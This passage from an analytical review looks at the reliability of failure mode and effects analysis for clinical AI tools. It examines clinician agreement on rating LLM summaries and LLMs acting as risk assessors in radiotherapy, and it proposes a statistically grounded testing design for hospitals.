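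The small number of patients is a more serious limitation. The 36 summaries came from four patients, nine for each, and a complicated drug history could cause similar errors in all nine of a patient's summaries. If the results for summaries of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 36 summaries provide only as much information as about seven independent ones (36 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 7.2). All 36 also came from one model at one hospital.

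The list of 14 failure modes is therefore more likely than the agreement figures to be useful elsewhere. A second hospital could test the framework by giving clinicians who did not help develop it the written instructions and one summary for each of at least 30 patients. It should report agreement from the first round, before the clinicians discuss their assessments.

### When clinicians rate AI output

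Studies outside FMEA show how much clinicians can disagree about AI output. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 evaluators from Flemish hospitals and general practices, nearly all of them doctors, assessed 30 summaries. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries from real discharge letters that a physician had altered to protect patients' identities. For each summary, the evaluators answered 61 yes-or-no questions about layout and 33 about content, and rated overall quality from 1 to 4.

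Agreement on the same questions looks poor by kappa (median 0.36 between pairs of evaluators) but excellent by ICC (0.945). Deschepper attributes part of the gap to the large share of "yes" answers (88% for layout), because kappa falls when one answer dominates.

However, this effect cannot explain most of the gap in Ghent, because for yes-or-no answers it lowers a single-rater ICC in much the same way as it lowers kappa. A better explanation is that the two figures describe different things. Kappa compares one evaluator with another, while the ICC probably describes the average of all 31. Deschepper does not specify the form of ICC, but if it is the average, the Spearman–Brown formula can be run backwards to find the reliability of one evaluator:

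r = 0.945 / (31 − 30 × 0.945) = 0.36

This is the same as the median kappa. The other ICCs shrink in a similar way:

| Questions | Reported ICC | Implied ICC for one evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| All yes-or-no questions | 0.945 | 0.36 |
| Layout | 0.961 | 0.44 |
| Content | 0.908 | 0.24 |
| Content of the medication section | 0.825 | 0.13 |
| Overall quality | 0.776 | 0.10 |

On this reading, the average rating from 31 clinicians would be dependable, but a hospital would learn very little from one clinician's ratings about which summaries were better. Few hospitals can spare 31 clinicians to assess each new tool.

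The medication section had the lowest agreement on content and the most hallucinations, at 7.8% of answers. Many of these involved disagreement about what counted as an error. In one case, a patient took vitamin D on admission but the discharge list did not mention it. The model described it as "unchanged", and only some evaluators called that a hallucination. The prompt's request for "temporary medication" was also ambiguous because it did not clearly define the term. Measuring an error rate therefore still requires judgement, and a hospital should agree on its definitions before it starts counting errors.

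Disagreement can also come from different views of good care. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to fictional messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together, then rated each response on eight 5-point scales without knowing which model had written it.

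The psychiatrists' single-rater ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The two scales closest to those of an FMEA had low ICCs, 0.186 for the severity of potential harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. Ratings on the two scales had a correlation of 0.914, so the psychiatrists seem to have given one overall impression of risk rather than two separate judgements. If FMEA assessors do the same with severity and occurrence, multiplying the scores will count that impression twice. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, where mistakes could be most dangerous.

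Some of the disagreement was systematic. On the scale for how well a response explained the limits of AI, one psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2. Another gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high ratings only if the response stated that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the other was satisfied if it recommended professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

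Averaging more ratings would not settle this question. The two psychiatrists' average ratings on that scale were 2.1 and 3.8. A panel with two people like the first and one like the second would average about 2.7, and one with the reverse mix about 3.3. If a hospital required an average of at least 3, its decision would depend on whom it invited. The study included only three psychiatrists, too few to show how common either view is.

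Jafari and colleagues also argue that the strictest psychiatrist was consistent, because this person rated the potential for harm highest as well. The evidence for that is weaker, because they describe the scales in two incompatible ways. They first define 5 as the best rating on every scale, but later treat higher harm ratings as more harm. This psychiatrist's average severity rating was 4.73, which is more plausible if 5 means safe. The direction of the scale does not affect the ICCs, as long as all three psychiatrists read it the same way.

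A low kappa or ICC does not always mean that patients are at risk. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two experts answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and a third reviewer settled their disagreements. In the larger of the study's two datasets, 8.4% of the disagreements were clinically significant, while 39.2% were between answers that meant the same thing. A hospital should therefore look at what its assessors disagree about, as well as how often they disagree.

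### Language models as FMEA assessors

If clinicians are scarce, a hospital might use an LLM for some of the FMEA work. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tried this at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston and reported it in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*. The centre had developed the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool that automatically outlines organs and tumours and plans radiotherapy. Two earlier FMEAs by human experts had listed 68 failure modes for one type of treatment and 290 for the wider process.

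Physicists, software developers and quality assurance engineers each chose an LLM from ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, phi4-reasoning-14B and GPT-OSS 120B, and wrote their own prompts to look for failures that those analyses had missed. The models generated 190 possible failures. The team removed 44 as irrelevant or meaningless and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones.

The models also scored the failures on the TG-100 scales. The team then set its own scores by consensus, without looking at the models' scores during the discussion.

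| Average score | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 110 |
| Experts | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 36 |

The models' average RPN was three times as high because they gave much higher scores for severity and detectability. The team contributed to this by keeping the version with the higher RPN whenever two models had proposed the same failure. The models may also have applied the TG-100 rule more literally, scoring the harm that would occur if nobody caught the failure. The experts knew the planner's safeguards well, but a team that includes a tool's developers may also be too confident in it. No incident data were available to show which scores were closer to the truth.

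The models also ranked the failures differently from the experts, so a simple correction for the models' high scores would not have helped. The concordance index, which is the share of pairs of failures that the models and the experts put in the same order, was 0.53, and guessing would give 0.50. This is close to no agreement, although Nair and colleagues call it "modest agreement". Of the 3,081 pairs, about 1,630 were in the same order, compared with about 1,540 expected by chance.

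The comparison was not entirely fair to the models, though, because different models scored different failures using different prompts. Some of the inconsistency may arise because one model tends to give higher scores than another. A fairer test would have one model score all 79 failures with the same prompt. Human teams can do just as badly, since the correlation between the two Colombo teams' RPNs was near zero.

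The models were more useful for finding failures. The experts gave three of the 79 an RPN above 125, and all three concerned unclear responsibility. The highest, with an RPN of 360, was that users might skip quality checks because they assume the software has already done them. Two groups of users in South Africa considered this plausible but thought their own safeguards made it unlikely. The other 76 had an RPN of 105 or less, so the experts considered most of the new failures minor.

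It is unclear how much of this success came from the models, because experienced staff guided them through repeated prompts and no comparison group of experts spent the same time brainstorming without an LLM. The small overlap between the London teams suggests that a new human team might also have found many new failures. The number of new failures also depends on what counts as new. One earlier analysis had already listed "necessary physics QA not performed", which resembles the top-ranked failure, but Nair and colleagues count the two separately because they have different causes.

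A smaller study had a more encouraging result for scoring. *Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology*, by Faught, Klages and colleagues, describes an FMEA at Ohio State University of an LLM that would advise physicists on policies and guidelines. Six physicists, working separately, listed a total of 22 different failures. Only one failure, that the LLM might not keep up with changes in policy, appeared on all six lists, and 11 appeared on only one. An LLM analysing the same use listed ten failures, six of which the physicists had also found. The Jaccard index between its list and the physicists' combined list was 6/26, or 0.23, about the same as between the two London teams.

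For those six failures, the LLM's and the physicists' RPNs differed by up to 144 points but were always on the same side of the cut-off of 125. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the LLM gave nine of its ten failures an RPN above 125 and the physicists gave 14 of their 22 an RPN of at least 125. Two assessors who assigned high RPNs at random in those proportions would agree on any one failure about 61% of the time and on all six about 5% of the time.

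In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five LLMs consistently scored cybersecurity risks lower than human professionals did, so LLMs do not always overestimate risk. A hospital therefore cannot correct an LLM's scores by dividing them by a fixed number such as three.

Tests of LLMs as judges of medical text suggest that they do better when the task is specific. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, had three LLMs rate the severity of risky language in answers to patients' questions. Agreement was fair to good for easily recognised language, such as doses and instructions to start or stop a drug, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) of 0.53 to 0.71. Alpha was only 0.19 and 0.31 for mentions of high-risk drugs and overconfident claims, the two categories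 that need more clinical judgement. These figures measure only whether the models agreed with one another, and all three could make the same mistake.

An LLM can also rank texts well by number of errors while overestimating that number. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), an LLM looked for errors in summaries of psychiatric patients' records, and a human annotator decided which of them were real. The LLM reported an average of 4.3 more errors per summary than the annotator confirmed, and the ICC was only 0.105. But the rank correlation was 0.768, so the LLM could still help staff decide which summaries to check first. That correlation may overstate the agreement, because the annotator judged errors that the LLM had already flagged.

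Models released since the Houston study may score failures better. A hospital could test one by having it score the same failures several times with the same prompt, then comparing the results with independent scores from staff and, where possible, with measured error rates. Until such tests are done, the evidence supports using LLMs to suggest failures after the team has made its own list. Court and colleagues, in *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software*, used ChatGPT in this way to look for usability problems in the same radiotherapy planner. ChatGPT suggested 26, and the developers considered nine worth acting on.

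### A practical design

A hospital can assess an AI tool more reliably by measuring what it can and recording the judgements it still has to make. Suppose it wants to introduce an LLM that drafts discharge summaries for a doctor to check and sign. One failure mode is a draft with the wrong drug or dose.

The hospital first defines what counts as a wrong drug or dose. It then runs the tool on the records of 300 past patients, and pharmacists compare the drafts with the records. To measure detectability, it plants 60 such errors in test drafts and asks doctors to check them at their normal speed. The results might look like this:

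| | Test result | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a wrong drug or dose | 4 of 300 | 1.3% | 0.5% to 3.4% |
| Planted errors that doctors miss | 6 of 60 | 10% | 5% to 20% |

If the hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year, it can expect about 267 drafts with this error, of which doctors would miss about 27. Combining the low ends of the two intervals gives about five missed errors a year, and combining the high ends gives about 136. This range is wide but more informative than an RPN, because staff can discuss whether 27 missed errors a year would be acceptable and compare that figure with the number of such errors in summaries doctors write themselves. The true number may be higher, since doctors who know they are in a test will probably check more carefully than usual.

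Severity still depends on judgement. Staff should score it independently before they discuss it, so that the hospital has a record of their original opinions. If the ICC for one assessor is 0.3, the average of about ten assessors' scores has a reliability of 0.8. With an ICC as low as the psychiatrists' 0.186 for severity, it would take 18 assessors to reach the same reliability. After scoring, the assessors can discuss the failures they disagree on most, and the hospital can publish the spread of scores before and after.

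Ten assessors at one hospital do not make its results valid for another. Suppose 30% of the variation in individual scores reflects how staff at that hospital generally see the failures, and 70% is individual error. Suppose also that one third of the 30% is specific to the hospital, because of its workflow or its habits, and other hospitals share the remaining two thirds. The average of ten assessors has a reliability of 0.81 within the hospital. But its expected correlation with the average of ten assessors at a similar hospital elsewhere is only

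0.20 / (0.30 + 0.70 / 10) = 0.54

With 100 assessors at each hospital, the correlation would rise to 0.65, and adding more could not raise it above 0.67. Staff in Detroit and Boston used identical machines but chose quite different top failures, so differences between sites can be substantial.

Adding a second team is therefore more useful than enlarging the first if the results are meant to apply elsewhere. The second team should ideally come from another hospital and score the same list independently. Emert and colleagues used a similar approach for proton therapy, in which several centres scored the same failure modes and all assumed that no patient-specific checks were in place. For an AI tool, both teams should score the same version and assume the same human review. Each team should also draw up its own list of possible failures before it sees the shared one.

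The hospital should then check whether plausible changes in the scores would change its decision. On the TG-100 scales, the measured rates for a wrong drug or dose correspond to an O of 8 and a D of 7. With a severity of 7, the RPN is 392. If the true values are at the low end (O 7, D 6 and S 6), the RPN is still 252, so the hospital would act on this failure under any of the usual cut-offs. If a failure is so close to the cut-off that a one-point change could reverse the decision, the team should collect more data or discuss it further.

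In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters classified messages that users might send to a mental health chatbot. Fifty-two items needed a decision because the raters had differed in some way, and on 34 of these they disagreed about severity. The more experienced rater's answer became the official one, but the researchers kept the other rater's answers and recalculated all their conclusions with them. A hospital that has kept its assessors' independent scores can likewise recalculate its results with each assessor's scores in turn.

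After an update, the hospital should repeat the tests rather than ask staff whether the old scores still seem right. Mercolli and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent set of test cases, including corrupted and deliberately misleading inputs. The hospital should also retest after any change to the prompt, the underlying model or the way doctors review the drafts. But a small test can miss a serious decline. If the true error rate tripled from 1.3% to 4%, comparing two separate samples of 300 drafts each would show a statistically significant difference only about half the time. Testing both versions on the same cases and counting doctors' corrections in daily use would help.

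Current guidance supports parts of this design. Joyce and colleagues recommend that health systems assess each tool's risks by severity and likelihood, test the tool locally, set safety thresholds for monitoring it and review it again when it changes. They also want vendors to disclose updates that may affect safety. But Joyce and colleagues do not mention FMEA or set a standard for how closely assessors should agree. Health systems organise the assessment in their own ways, and at Bryan Health, for example, five specialist groups each complete a 12-question assessment.

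The full design takes time that many hospitals do not have. Checking 300 drafts at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, about half the staff time of a typical FMEA, before anyone has scored severity or tested the doctors. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues report that during a six-month trial of FMEA in a children's hospital, staff completed only eight of 19 proposed analyses and dropped seven because they had no time. Joyce and colleagues accept lighter monitoring for low-risk tools, and the initial assessment of these tools could be lighter too.

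Hospitals that use the same version of a tool could also share some of the work. One hospital could measure how often the tool gets a drug wrong, and others with similar patients and records could use the result. But each hospital would still need to find out how many of those errors its own doctors catch.
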